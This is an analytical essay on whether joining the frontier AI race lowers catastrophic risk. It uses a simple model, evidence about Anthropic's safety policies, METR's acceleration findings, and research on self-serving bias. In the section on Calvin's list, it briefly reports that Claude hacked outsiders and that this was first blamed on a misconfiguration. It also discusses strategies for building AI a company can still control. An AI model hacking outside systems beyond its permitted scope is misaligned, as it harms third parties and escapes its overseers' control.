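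## Does joining the AI race lower the danger?

Szilard and Bethe could not know in advance whether taking part would do more good than harm, and neither can the people who join AI companies. But they can work out what the answer depends on. For a company deciding whether to enter the race, a simple model has five quantities:

- *r* is the chance of catastrophe if a reckless developer leads.
- *c* is the chance of catastrophe if the careful company leads.
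- *s* is the chance that the careful company ends up leading.
- *i* is how far the careful company's example lowers *r* when a reckless developer leads anyway.
- *a* is the acceleration cost of the careful company's entry.

If the careful company stays out, a reckless developer leads and the chance of catastrophe is *r*. If it joins, the chance is *sc* + (1 − *s*)(*r* − *i*) + *a*. Joining therefore lowers the danger if

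*s*(*r* − *c*) + (1 − *s*)*i* > *a*

The first term is the good the company does by winning, and the second is the good it does by influencing whoever beats it.

The result is sensitive to how careful the company really is. Suppose, for illustration, that *r* is 0.25, *c* is 0.15, *s* is 0.3 and *i* is 0.02. The first term is then 0.03 and the second 0.014, so the left side is 0.044, and joining helps if the extra haste adds less than 4.4 percentage points of danger. But if the company is less careful than it thinks and *c* is really 0.22, the first term falls to 0.009 and the left side to 0.023. If haste adds three points of danger, joining helps in the first case and does harm in the second, though the company has the same good intentions in both. In the second case, more than half of the benefit comes from the company's example, so a company only slightly safer than its rivals has to justify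 joining mainly by its effect on them.

The harm from acceleration is easier to picture as lost time. Suppose, again only for illustration, that each extra year of preparation would lower the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points. The company would then do more harm than good if it brought dangerous systems forward by more than about 26 months in the first case, or about 14 months in the second.

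How much a new company speeds up the AI race also depends on when it enters. One more well-funded competitor probably sped it up more in 2015, when OpenAI was founded, than in 2021, when Anthropic was, although Anthropic has since become one of the leaders.

An employee can use the same reasoning on a smaller scale. A safety researcher who lowers *c* by a tenth of a point lowers the overall danger by 0.03 points on these figures, and hardly affects *a*. A colleague who makes the company's models more capable raises both *s* and *a*, and can't easily tell which effect matters more.

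The model assumes that only the leader's carefulness matters, but a catastrophe could also come from the company in third place. It treats the quantities as independent, though a company that gets further ahead may raise *s*, *i* and *a* at once. It also lumps every kind of catastrophe together and leaves out what the same people could have done elsewhere.

The model also treats *r* as fixed, but a company can help change it by supporting laws that bind everyone. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) asks people building superintelligence to do everything in their power to change the circumstances, as Coady asks of anyone who pleads necessity. A company can lower the danger by getting a good law passed, even if it never leads the race, or raise it by weakening a law, even if its own models are safe.

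### How much safer the careful company is

Any values for *r* and *c* are guesses about systems that do not exist yet. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent is about AI in general and does not compare Anthropic's safety with that of its rivals.

The best evidence about *c* comes from outsiders who have checked the company's claims about its current models. METR, the organisation that Benton joined, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of AI doing AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). A survey of how staff used the models had a small sample and poorly framed questions, and the report's argument did not account for the chance that AI could speed up research substantially at an early stage.

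METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, was more favorable to the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

To its credit, Anthropic allowed outside reviews and left the reviewers free to publish an unfavourable verdict. A company that publishes no risk report avoids this kind of criticism without being any safer. Still, METR's reviews cover present models, and the founders feared much stronger ones. Like every developer, Anthropic also has obvious reasons to underestimate *c*.

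### What rivals copied

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 is probably the clearest example of a practice that spread. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind did so the next May. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish their own frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

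That is quick for an industry, but Anthropic can't take all the credit. METR, then called ARC Evals, had promoted the idea and advised Anthropic on its version. Two years later, METR (2025) described its research as feeding directly into companies' risk management. So some of the influence came from an organisation that trains no frontier models, which supports doubts that anyone has to join the race to improve it. But METR's idea might not have spread if no leading company had been willing to try it first.

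The companies kept their frameworks but weakened or dropped the promise to stop. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise ten months later, for a similar reason. A practice that lasts only while rivals follow it helps least when a reckless developer is leading, which is the situation *i* is supposed to measure.

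Laws may preserve safety practices better than voluntary commitments do. California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so they can't simply abandon the practice when it becomes inconvenient. Amodei says Anthropic played a key role in getting the law passed and argued for a stronger version. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) points out that the company refused to back an earlier California bill until legislators had removed key provisions. Both accounts can be true, and together they suggest that Anthropic's political influence can raise or lower the danger.

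Rivals have not followed Anthropic's example in other areas. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic still supports export controls on advanced chips but OpenAI no longer does.

Sometimes a rival sets the example instead, as OpenAI did in November 2026 when it published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how badly a model predicts text. Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch", because laboratories guard these figures closely and OpenAI had no assurance that others would do the same. He acknowledges that OpenAI may also expect to benefit from a limit based on this measure. If the disclosure was sincere, it could mean that Anthropic's years of warnings have influenced OpenAI, which would raise *i*. It could also mean that OpenAI was never as reckless as Anthropic's founders thought, which would lower *r* and weaken the case for competing with it.

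The dates of these policies are documented, but we can only guess how much they lower the chance of catastrophe and how many of them would have existed without Anthropic.

### How far Anthropic has sped itself up

Of the possible harms of joining the race, acceleration has the best data, though not quite the data needed to measure it. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal records and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

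The main estimate in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) is that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, and was confident that growth in training compute did not explain it.

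METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That is a good reason to keep the evidence secret, and it also shows that Anthropic thinks its discoveries could add to the harm from acceleration if they spread. But outsiders have to take METR's word for much of the finding. It helps that METR took no payment from Anthropic.

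Anthropic's public account was more cautious than its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it still thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The difference between 1.97 and two is trivial, but a reader of the public version could easily have thought the threshold was some way off.

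The threshold matters because Anthropic's conditional commitments to delay depend partly on whether its models dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its definition of such a speed-up. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra 2026). She reasons that research needs computing power for experiments as well as ideas, so AI must speed up researchers' labour by much more than a factor of two to double overall progress. Her rough estimate is a factor of ten. Her colleague Thomas Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled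 researchers' output, provided that the code was as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagree, and both estimates come from economic models that may not describe AI research well.

Critics take the speed-up as proof of bad faith. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, accuses Anthropic of warning the public about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, while telling investors it is a competitive advantage. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that Amodei published his September essay while METR was still working inside the company. The contrast is embarrassing, but it doesn't prove he was insincere, because he had especially good reason to be alarmed if AI was already doubling the pace of his own company's progress.

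METR, however, measured how fast Anthropic is going, while *a* depends on how much sooner *everyone* reaches dangerous systems because Anthropic exists. A company could double its own speed without changing when dangerous systems arrive, if a rival would have got there first anyway. It could also make them arrive much sooner without speeding up, by frightening its rivals into moving faster.

There is some evidence that much of the acceleration would have happened anyway. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of AI capability it studied, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first well-known one in September 2024. Any developer with strong coding models can also use them to speed up its research, so Anthropic's rivals would probably have discovered this too. When METR included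 models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Zarkesh thinks Anthropic significantly accelerated the race. He says the company first doubted whether it should do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He also says its hawkish attitude to competitors and China has hampered cooperation, which could lose far more time than a faster training run. This is one well-placed former employee's judgement, and he doesn't quantify it.

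So METR has measured an input to *a*, but nobody has measured *a* itself. The finding still matters because faster progress makes haste more dangerous. If models improve twice as fast, a month of preparation has to cover twice as much new capability, unless AI speeds up safety research just as much. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

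### Refusing the Pentagon

Part of the case for joining is that a frontier company has something powerful people want, so it can insist on limits. In February 2026 Anthropic tried this with the US government.

As Wiblin, who presents the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes the dispute, Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited using its AI for mass domestic surveillance or letting it decide on its own to kill people. The Trump administration demanded that Anthropic remove these limits, and it refused. Rather than simply ending the contract, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries. The label bars Anthropic from federal contracts and isolates it from other companies that do business with the government. Wiblin thought the label could destroy the company if it stayed in place.

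OpenAI and Microsoft supported the legal case against the label, even though they compete with Anthropic. But OpenAI and xAI also offered the Pentagon looser terms than Anthropic's. According to Wiblin, within about a month the government had accepted the same conditions for ending a contract from OpenAI that it had supposedly found intolerable from Anthropic.

The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic takes its promises seriously, because the company kept one when doing so could have ruined it. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic has leverage over the government, which could buy from other companies. The dispute is also more relevant to fears of concentrated power than to fears of runaway AI, because the limits concerned what a government could do with a system that worked as intended.

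Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued that Anthropic should have expected this. He reasoned that if AI is as powerful as Amodei says, no government will let a private company control it, so the company must submit or be destroyed. Wiblin replies that this may predict how powerful people behave, but doesn't make it acceptable. He adds that a government worried about private power would have acted against the whole industry instead of punishing one company over a contract. These are good answers to the claim that Anthropic was *wrong* to refuse, but Thompson's prediction is still a problem for the model. If governments take control of the strongest systems, a careful company may lead only until the authorities want its models for something, and *c* will then depend on how careful the authorities are.

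Palmer Luckey, who founded the military contractor Anduril, objected that elected leaders, not corporate executives, should regulate the armed forces. Wiblin grants that this could justify ending the contract and finding another supplier, but not forcing a company to work on something it opposes. A poll he cites found Americans nearly twice as likely to support companies restricting military use of their AI as to oppose it.

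### Two lists from one year

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 53 for the advocacy group Encode, published a list of things Anthropic had done in the past year that seemed inconsistent with its warnings. Amodei replied at length and offered his own list. Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange. The table groups Calvin's nine items by how Amodei answered them.

| What Calvin listed | How Amodei answered |
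|---|---|
| An in-house chip team; deals for $500 billion of computing power; Claude "leading" 26 per cent of AI development tasks; heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research | These are ordinary business and came before his call to slow down |
| A new safety policy without the unilateral promise to pause; a weaker compliance framework with nothing binding on the use of models inside the company | Anthropic needed the flexibility |
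| A letter to Congress, later walked back, that blamed a misconfiguration after Claude had hacked outsiders; the comment "you can't do safety from second place"; a draft bill that would override much state law | Anthropic could have handled these better, but no company makes zero mistakes |

Amodei's list included Anthropic's support for SB 53 when regulation was very unpopular, its strict biological safeguards, the delay of its Mythos model, and its dispute with the Pentagon. He also cited his support for export controls, the company's refusal to sell to businesses based in China, its detailed risk reports, and its recent contribution of 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund. He said these steps were commercially costly and far outweighed the items on Calvin's list.

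Mowshowitz agrees that they were costly, though he thinks other legitimate considerations forced the company to take several of them. Costly steps are evidence that a company means what it says, but their cost is a poor guide to how much danger they remove. Anthropic could spend a great deal on filtering out questions about biological weapons and still do little about runaway AI. Amodei and Calvin are also mostly discussing different parts of the inequality. Most of Amodei's items concern how careful Anthropic is and how it influences others. Calvin's first four concern acceleration, and calling them ordinary business doesn't answer that concern, because companies accelerate AI largely by doing ordinary business quickly.

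The comment about second place matters because (1 − *s*)*i* in the model is the safety that a company achieves from behind. If the comment were literally true, that term would be zero, and the left side would fall from 0.044 to 0.03 with the first set of figures and from 0.023 to 0.009 with the second. Amodei's reply to Calvin was milder. He said that the race to the top works "hugely more" effectively if the company is at the frontier, where he admitted the company also adds to the acceleration cost.

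The draft bill shows how a company can also affect *r*. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft put the company's published proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that people who circulate a bill are asking for what is in it. He thought the draft was stronger in some ways than a rival federal bill, but not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Legislators don't usually adopt a company's draft unchanged, so the damage may have been small. But a company that justifies its size by its influence on policy has to count its bad proposals as well as its good ones.

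### A lead of less than a month

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a LessWrong essay of 29 November, CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company is racing to build the most capable AI it can still control. CA23 expects it to then pause, use its lead to do safety research, and finally gamble on a "pivotal act", a drastic step that would stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. Amodei describes the race to the top differently.

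The essay calls the strategy deeply flawed but begins with six points in its favour, three of which fit the model directly. Anthropic's models are clearly less prone to everyday misbehaviour than OpenAI's, which is a reason to think *c* is lower than *r*. Commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, which could lower *r*. Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, which supports *i*. The cautious wording of this last point seems about right, given how the safety policies spread.

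The other three points concern the strategy as a whole. The first is that making humanity permanently safe from extinction is very hard, and Anthropic has one of the few plans that go all the way to that goal. This is a fair reply to critics who have no plan, though a complete plan can still do harm. The second is that Anthropic's strategy might be the best available if the risk from misaligned AI is negligible, but its founders can't rely on this defence because they justify joining by saying that the risk is serious. The third is that people today are not very moral, which might be a reason for Anthropic to want power for itself. This is the weakest of the six points, since any developer could say the same and the people who would be subject to Anthropic's power have not agreed to it.

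The essay's most damaging claim is that Anthropic is on course to have less than a month of lead when it reaches the most capable AI it can control. Suppose the careful company is safer than a reckless one *only* because it uses this lead for safety research. At the invented rate of two points per year, a month is worth about 0.17 points, so *c* would be about 0.248 instead of 0.15. The first term of the inequality, the benefit of winning, would then be 0.0005, much smaller than the 0.014 for the company's influence on others.

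Anthropic can answer that it is safer in ways that don't depend on being ahead, such as better day-to-day testing and monitoring of its models. It could also gain time if governments made its rivals wait. Both answers are reasonable, but they rely on care and policy, and neither requires Anthropic to be first.

The lead is a forecast, like *s*, and could be too long or too short. The day after the essay appeared, Anthropic announced a six-week delay, which is longer than the lead the essay expects the company to have. If no rival has overtaken Anthropic when the delayed model comes out, either its lead was longer than six weeks or its rivals slowed down too.

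## Can people judge fairly that their own organisation is the lesser evil?

People have to estimate how careful an AI company is compared with its rivals, and how much it makes them hurry. The staff usually know the company best, but most of them have something to gain from a flattering estimate. Self-serving bias is the tendency to sincerely reach the judgement that suits one's own interest or self-image. A biased person believes the flattering estimate, so unlike a liar, she can't choose to give a more accurate one.

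Someone who defends joining as the lesser evil has to judge that their own company is careful, that its rivals are reckless and that nobody can stop the race. Researchers have studied judgements like each of these, but mostly among students and online volunteers with very little at stake.

### "We are the careful ones"

Most people rate themselves as more moral than the average person. Tappin and McKay (2016), in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, tried to measure how much of this is unreasonable. They analysed how 270 people rated themselves and the average person on 30 traits, from one to seven. On honesty, people rated themselves 5.9 on average and the average person 4.4.

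Part of that gap is defensible, because people know much more about themselves than about strangers, and a cautious person will place strangers nearer the middle of the scale. But nearly everyone says they are honest, and someone who believes this about herself has some reason to believe it about others. Tappin and McKay therefore worked out how highly people could reasonably rate themselves, given how they rated others and how similar everyone's self-ratings were. On moral traits, 90 per cent of people rated themselves higher than that, compared with 81 per cent on traits such as competence and only 50 per cent on traits such as warmth.

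One likely reason is that moral words are vague, so people can define them by what they already do well. "Careful" is just as vague when it describes an AI company. Safe Superintelligence could say it is careful because it sells nothing, OpenAI because it releases its models gradually so that people can adapt, and Anthropic because it publishes long reports on risk. These are all real precautions, and each company can rank itself the most careful by its own definition.

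The comparison is limited because rating "the average person" is different from rating a competitor whose record one has followed for years. Tappin and McKay also did not test whether people who feel superior behave any worse. Of the studies that *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* reviews, some found no effect on behaviour, and in others people behaved better after feeling superior. So a company that thinks well of itself won't necessarily be careless, but its staff may be poor judges of how much more careful it is than its rivals.

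### "The others are reckless"

People can find it convenient to believe that others are doing wrong. In an experiment by the economists Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech, people were more willing to accept money for a mouse's death when someone else in their group might cause it anyway.

Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2015), in *Conveniently Upset*, tested whether people come to believe the worst of others when they can gain by it. They changed a standard game, in which one player decides how much to take from another, so that the other player could secretly accept a side payment that left less for the two to share. The experimenters let some deciders take more than others could. Those who could take more did so, and they were more likely to believe the other player had accepted the side payment, even when they could win a prize for being right.

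If people really do this, an AI founder who wants to race has a motive to believe that his rivals are unscrupulous. But when Verrina (2023), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, ran a similar experiment with more participants, he did not reproduce the main results. If anything, people's beliefs were biased in the opposite direction. After considering two other attempts to repeat the work, he concluded that such beliefs were "quite sensitive and hard to capture". The original experiment is therefore weak evidence that AI founders imagine their rivals' recklessness.

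An older study is probably a better guide. In 1954 Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril asked Princeton and Dartmouth students to count the fouls in a rough football match between their universities. Each team's supporters counted fewer fouls by their own side than the opposing supporters did. A rough match has many doubtful incidents, so the students could interpret them differently without inventing anything.

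AI companies also have incidents that are open to interpretation. Amodei judged Anthropic's incidents less severe than OpenAI's, and he may well be right. But Anthropic first explained Claude's hacking as a misconfiguration, which sounds like bad luck. People tend to see bad luck more readily in their own failures than in a rival's, so someone who works for neither company should count the incidents.

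### "Nobody can stop the race"

Stopping the race depends partly on whether the companies could agree on terms, and taking a side tends to change what people think is fair. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues showed this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Participants played the two sides in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, in which the plaintiff claimed $100,000. Everyone read the same case file. Before bargaining, they guessed how much a judge who had read the file had awarded, and said what settlement they thought was fair.

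Some participants learned which side they were on before they read the file, and others only afterwards. When participants knew their side first, the two sides' guesses about the judge's award were further apart, and they were less likely to settle. Everybody knew their side by the time they bargained, so the difference must have come from how they had read the file. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, a review of this and related experiments, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) also attributed the difference to selective evaluation of information. Across the series, plaintiffs' guesses about the award were almost twice as high as defendants' guesses.

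Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. Again, people who knew their side before reading settled less often, but the effect was much smaller. Hippel and Hoeppner considered the replication a success, although their Bayesian analysis gave most of the weight to the hypothesis of no effect. The bias is probably real but weaker than the first experiment suggested.

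Suppose the leading AI companies try to negotiate a limit on how fast they improve their models. The company in front will probably think it fair for everyone to slow down equally, which would keep it in front, as Amodei hoped in September. A company in third place may think it fair to catch up first. If each sincerely believes its own terms are generous, the talks may fail, and each will seem to have evidence that the other never meant to stop. The belief that nobody can stop the race would then be true partly because the people who hold it are biased.

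### What arguing for a side does to people

The founders of AI companies spend much of their time persuading recruits, investors and officials. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied whether people who set out to persuade others also persuade themselves. They used international debating competitions, where the organisers randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a motion. In one round, for example, the debaters argued over whether to regret the introduction of free movement within the European Union.

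The study covered 473 debaters from 58 countries at four competitions. The researchers asked them how likely various factual statements were to be true and offered prizes for accuracy. Before the debaters knew the motion, the two sides gave the same answers on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, each side was more inclined to believe the statements that helped its case, with a gap of about seven percentage points between the sides. Debaters also became more confident that teams arguing their side in other rooms would win, with a gap of about six points. Their willingness to give money to charities connected with the motion hardly changed.

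The gaps between the two sides were about as large after an hour of debate as before it, though by then the debaters could list more of the other side's arguments. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. Experienced debaters were about half as biased on the facts as other debaters, but just as biased about how strong their side was. Most of the gap on facts remained the next day.

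Schwardmann and colleagues found effects only about a fifth as large as those in the average laboratory study, but even small biases can matter when a decision is close. In the last section's model, suppose a company puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent if a reckless rival leads and 15 per cent if it leads itself. If it has overestimated the first figure by 3.5 points and underestimated the second by the same amount, the true gap is three points instead of ten. If its entry then adds three points of danger through haste, the company will do harm while believing that it does good. Nobody has shown, however, that people misjudge the chance of extinction by as much as debaters misjudge facts about Europe.

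Unlike the debaters, people who work at AI companies chose their side, often because they already believed in it. An employee's good opinion of her company may therefore be her reason for joining rather than a result of working there. But the debaters' opinions shifted after only a quarter of an hour of collecting arguments for a position somebody else had picked for them, and an employee may collect arguments for her company's position for years. The researchers also found that debaters whose beliefs happened to match their side got higher scores. If sincere advocates are more persuasive in business too, companies will tend to promote the people with the fewest doubts.

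### What insiders stand to gain

Ivan Vendrov, who used to work at Anthropic, wrote in *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (October 2026) that a "fear-greed complex" had paralysed him there three years earlier, and that he now saw it all over the San Francisco Bay Area. He describes people who are worried and barely thinking, surrounded by rumours of enormous funding rounds and odd financial arrangements.

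Fear and greed usually pull people in opposite directions. Someone who is afraid of working in a mine will stay out unless the pay is very good. But the argument for joining allows someone who is frightened of AI to act on that fear by helping to build it, and to get rich doing so. Since he never has to choose between the two motives, he may never find out which one moved him.

Shares strengthen this effect, because they reward growth much more directly than a salary does. A researcher who owns a lot of them gains when her company trains a more capable model and attracts more customers, both of which also speed up the race. Carlsmith's plan to be able to afford to leave shows that he recognised the problem.

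Status and loyalty can influence people who don't care much about money. Vendrov argues that Anthropic will generally do whatever increases its power as long as it doesn't look like the villain, or at least looks no worse than Sam Altman. He says the staff sincerely want to be good in their own eyes, in their colleagues' and in those of thinkers they admire, that the company has made serious sacrifices for this, and that many people there are wholeheartedly trying to do good. But he thinks an organisation that size can only coordinate around a simple message, and that Anthropic's is "we are the good guys".

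An employee who believes that message will find it painful to conclude that the company is doing harm, because the conclusion would also apply to her and her friends.

The scientists who had stayed at Los Alamos most often told Rotblat they did so out of curiosity. Vendrov similarly portrays Anthropic's founders as earnest nerds who love knowledge. Curiosity doesn't feel like a conflict of interest, since nobody gets paid for it, but an engineer who has found the most absorbing problem of her life has a strong motive to believe she ought to be working on it.

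His essay is evidence of what one former employee saw and felt, but much of the rest is interpretation. He says he imagined the scene in which the founders, in a tent at a desert festival, decide that "There is nobody else who can." His theory about power is also hard to test, because almost anything Anthropic did would fit it. If the company gives way to a rival, he can say it wants power, and if it makes a sacrifice, such as refusing the Pentagon, he can say it wants to look good.

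### The appeal of dirty hands

The philosophy of dirty hands can flatter the people who use it. Hall (2026), in *Seductions of Power*, argues that the theory presents politicians who do terrible things for the public good as brave servants who ruin themselves for everyone else. Hall calls the theory seductive because that role is attractive. He draws on Weber's warning that vanity is the great enemy of responsible politics, because power makes people feel that they are shaping history. Politicians who enjoy that feeling will be too ready to believe that they are the ones who must act.

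Hall worries mainly about claims of necessity. He follows the political theorist Judith Shklar, who thought that much of what rulers called necessary was only what they wanted. Advisers will always tell a leader deciding whether to order torture that this time it really is necessary. He adds that most torturers have thought of themselves as guardians of the common good. Since he rejects the idea that most torture was necessary, he thinks most of these sincere people were wrong. He concludes that responsible leaders should be extraordinarily sceptical whenever they are told they must do something terrible, and that citizens should be sceptical of leaders who say they must.

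This is a strong argument against relying on sincerity, because if most people who sincerely pleaded necessity were mistaken, a founder's sincerity does very little to show that the world needs her company. But Hall is writing about violence by politicians, who often have secrecy and the police to help them, and it is much less clear that starting a company is wrong than that torture is. He also accepts that a real emergency could occur. A founder could reply that scepticism is risky too, since a sceptic might have dismissed the threat of a German bomb in 1939. That reply justifies investigating a possible emergency quickly, but not letting the person who would lead the response decide whether there is one.

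### Mistakes that need no bad motive

Even if nobody had any of these interests, too many groups might still enter the race. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several groups that can each do something that affects everybody. All of them care only about the common good, and each goes ahead if its own honest but imperfect estimate suggests that the action would help. Because one group is enough, the most optimistic group decides for everyone, and the more groups there are, the further its estimate is likely to be above the truth. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

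Suppose ten groups are each deciding whether to start a frontier AI company, and the world would in fact be better off if none of them did. Say that the true value of starting one is one standard deviation below break-even, where the standard deviation measures the typical size of a group's error. A group will then enter only if it overestimates the value by more than one standard deviation. If the errors follow a bell curve, the probability of this is *p* = 0.159, or about 0.16. The probability that at least one of *N* groups enters is

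1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* = 1 − 0.841^10 ≈ 0.82

Although each group is quite likely to get the answer right, at least one will probably get it wrong. With only four groups, the chance of this is already about a half.

Self-serving bias makes this worse. If each group also overestimates its own value by half a standard deviation, each group's chance of entering rises to 0.31, and the chance that at least one enters rises to 0.98.

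A group can correct for the unilateralist's curse without talking to the others by asking what it would believe if it were the only one that thought entering was a good idea. The others' reluctance would be evidence that it had overestimated the value of entering. In one version of the model, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that with two groups, each should act only if its estimate is more than 0.54 standard deviations above break-even. With four groups, the threshold rises to one standard deviation. A founder who thinks her company would do slightly more good than harm should therefore probably not start it.

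The model fits AI imperfectly. It assumes that the action is equally good or bad whoever takes it, but founders say it matters a great deal who builds AI. It also assumes that the groups' errors are independent. Several founders came out of the same company and knew the same arguments, so they probably erred in the same direction. If all ten groups made the same error, the chance that anyone would enter would fall back to 0.16, but if one entered, all ten would. The founders also decided one after another. Anthropic's founders could see that others had already entered, but not everyone who had thought about starting a laboratory and decided against it.

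The curse can also stop groups from doing something good. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same mathematics applies when any one group can block a plan that needs everybody, as with vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. Suppose all ten companies must agree to a slowdown, and its true benefit is one standard deviation of the companies' errors in judging it. Each company will wrongly refuse with probability 0.16, so at least one will refuse with probability 0.82. A voluntary agreement is therefore likely to fail even among well-meaning companies. This is a good reason to want a law, which would not let the most reluctant company decide for the others.

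To avoid the unilateralist's curse, Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people would act alone less readily. A reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that they concede the historical record does not clearly support this principle. Some good things happen because one group doesn't wait for the rest. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy without waiting for its rivals, and they then copied it. But a company can withdraw a policy that turns out badly, so the advice to wait matters most for steps it can't reverse, such as showing its rivals how to build a stronger model.

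### What bias does not prove

A founder who will make billions if people believe that her company is safe may still be right that it is safe. Showing that she is biased gives people a reason to put less weight on her word, but it isn't evidence that her company is dangerous or that its rivals are careful. If they had only her word to go on, they should now be less sure whether the company is safe.

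Critics have interests too. Vendrov and Zarkesh both left Anthropic, and it is easier to be at peace with leaving a company if the company deserved it. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against the race to superintelligence, so its staff routinely argue for one side, as the debaters did. Someone who gave up a fortune by refusing a job at an AI company on principle will not like hearing that she could have done more good by accepting it. On the whole, critics have less money at stake than founders do, which makes their bias easier to forgive but not necessarily smaller.

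Insiders' best reply is that they know more than outsiders, because they can see whether managers listen when a safety test goes badly. But the argument for joining depends on a comparison, and an employee usually knows much less about what happens inside OpenAI or Google DeepMind than inside her own company. She is likely to know her own company's good intentions and its rivals' public failures. People who have worked at two of the companies can compare them better, though their knowledge can become outdated. Anthropic's founders, for example, last saw OpenAI from the inside in 2020.

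Insiders are most believable when they say something that doesn't suit them. Amodei's admission that being ahead accelerates the field is therefore more credible than his claim that Anthropic's record supports its strategy. Staff warnings that AI might kill everyone are harder to judge. Saying this about one's own work looks like an admission against interest and takes some courage, but it also makes the work seem more important, and the argument for joining depends on the danger being great.

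### Checking the estimate

Warning people about self-serving bias does very little. In earlier research on the lawsuit, participants who learned about the bias expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) tested a different approach with 49 pairs of business students, who bargained over the same lawsuit with points towards their grades at stake. In 23 of the pairs, both students first wrote down the weaknesses in their own case.

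Nine of the 26 pairs who bargained without the lists failed to settle, compared with one of the 23 pairs who had them. With the lists, the average gap between the two sides' guesses of the judge's award fell from about $21,800 to about $4,700, and pairs spent half as much on legal fees. The experiment was small, and the original bias shrank when other researchers tested it again, so the lists' effect might shrink too. Still, writing a list worked when an hour of hearing the other side did not help the debaters. Perhaps people who hear an objection from an opponent mainly think about how to answer it.

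Amodei responded to Nathan Calvin's list of Anthropic's failings like a debate opponent, answering it and listing the company's merits. Going by the experiment, he would have learned more by writing Calvin's list himself. The heads of OpenAI and xAI could also list their own companies' failings, and employees could write down the best evidence that a rival is safer than their employer before deciding that it isn't.

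Outside rankings give people an estimate that their company did not make. For the summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of independent experts graded the leading developers. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, while OpenAI got a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta a D. The institute has been one of Anthropic's harshest critics, so it had no obvious reason to flatter the company, and the result is decent evidence that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals in ways that outsiders can see.

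Anthropic ranked first in an index of AI companies, but no company got better than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI that it could no longer control. Anthropic's staff could cite the index as evidence that their company is the best, and a critic could cite it as evidence that even the best is not nearly good enough. The argument for joining depends on a large difference between companies, and a panel that sees only published policies and answers to questionnaires can't tell how large the difference is. A ranking also gives companies a reason to work on whatever the panel can see. Reviewers such as METR can check more when they have access to a company's internal records, but they have mostly examined one company at a time.

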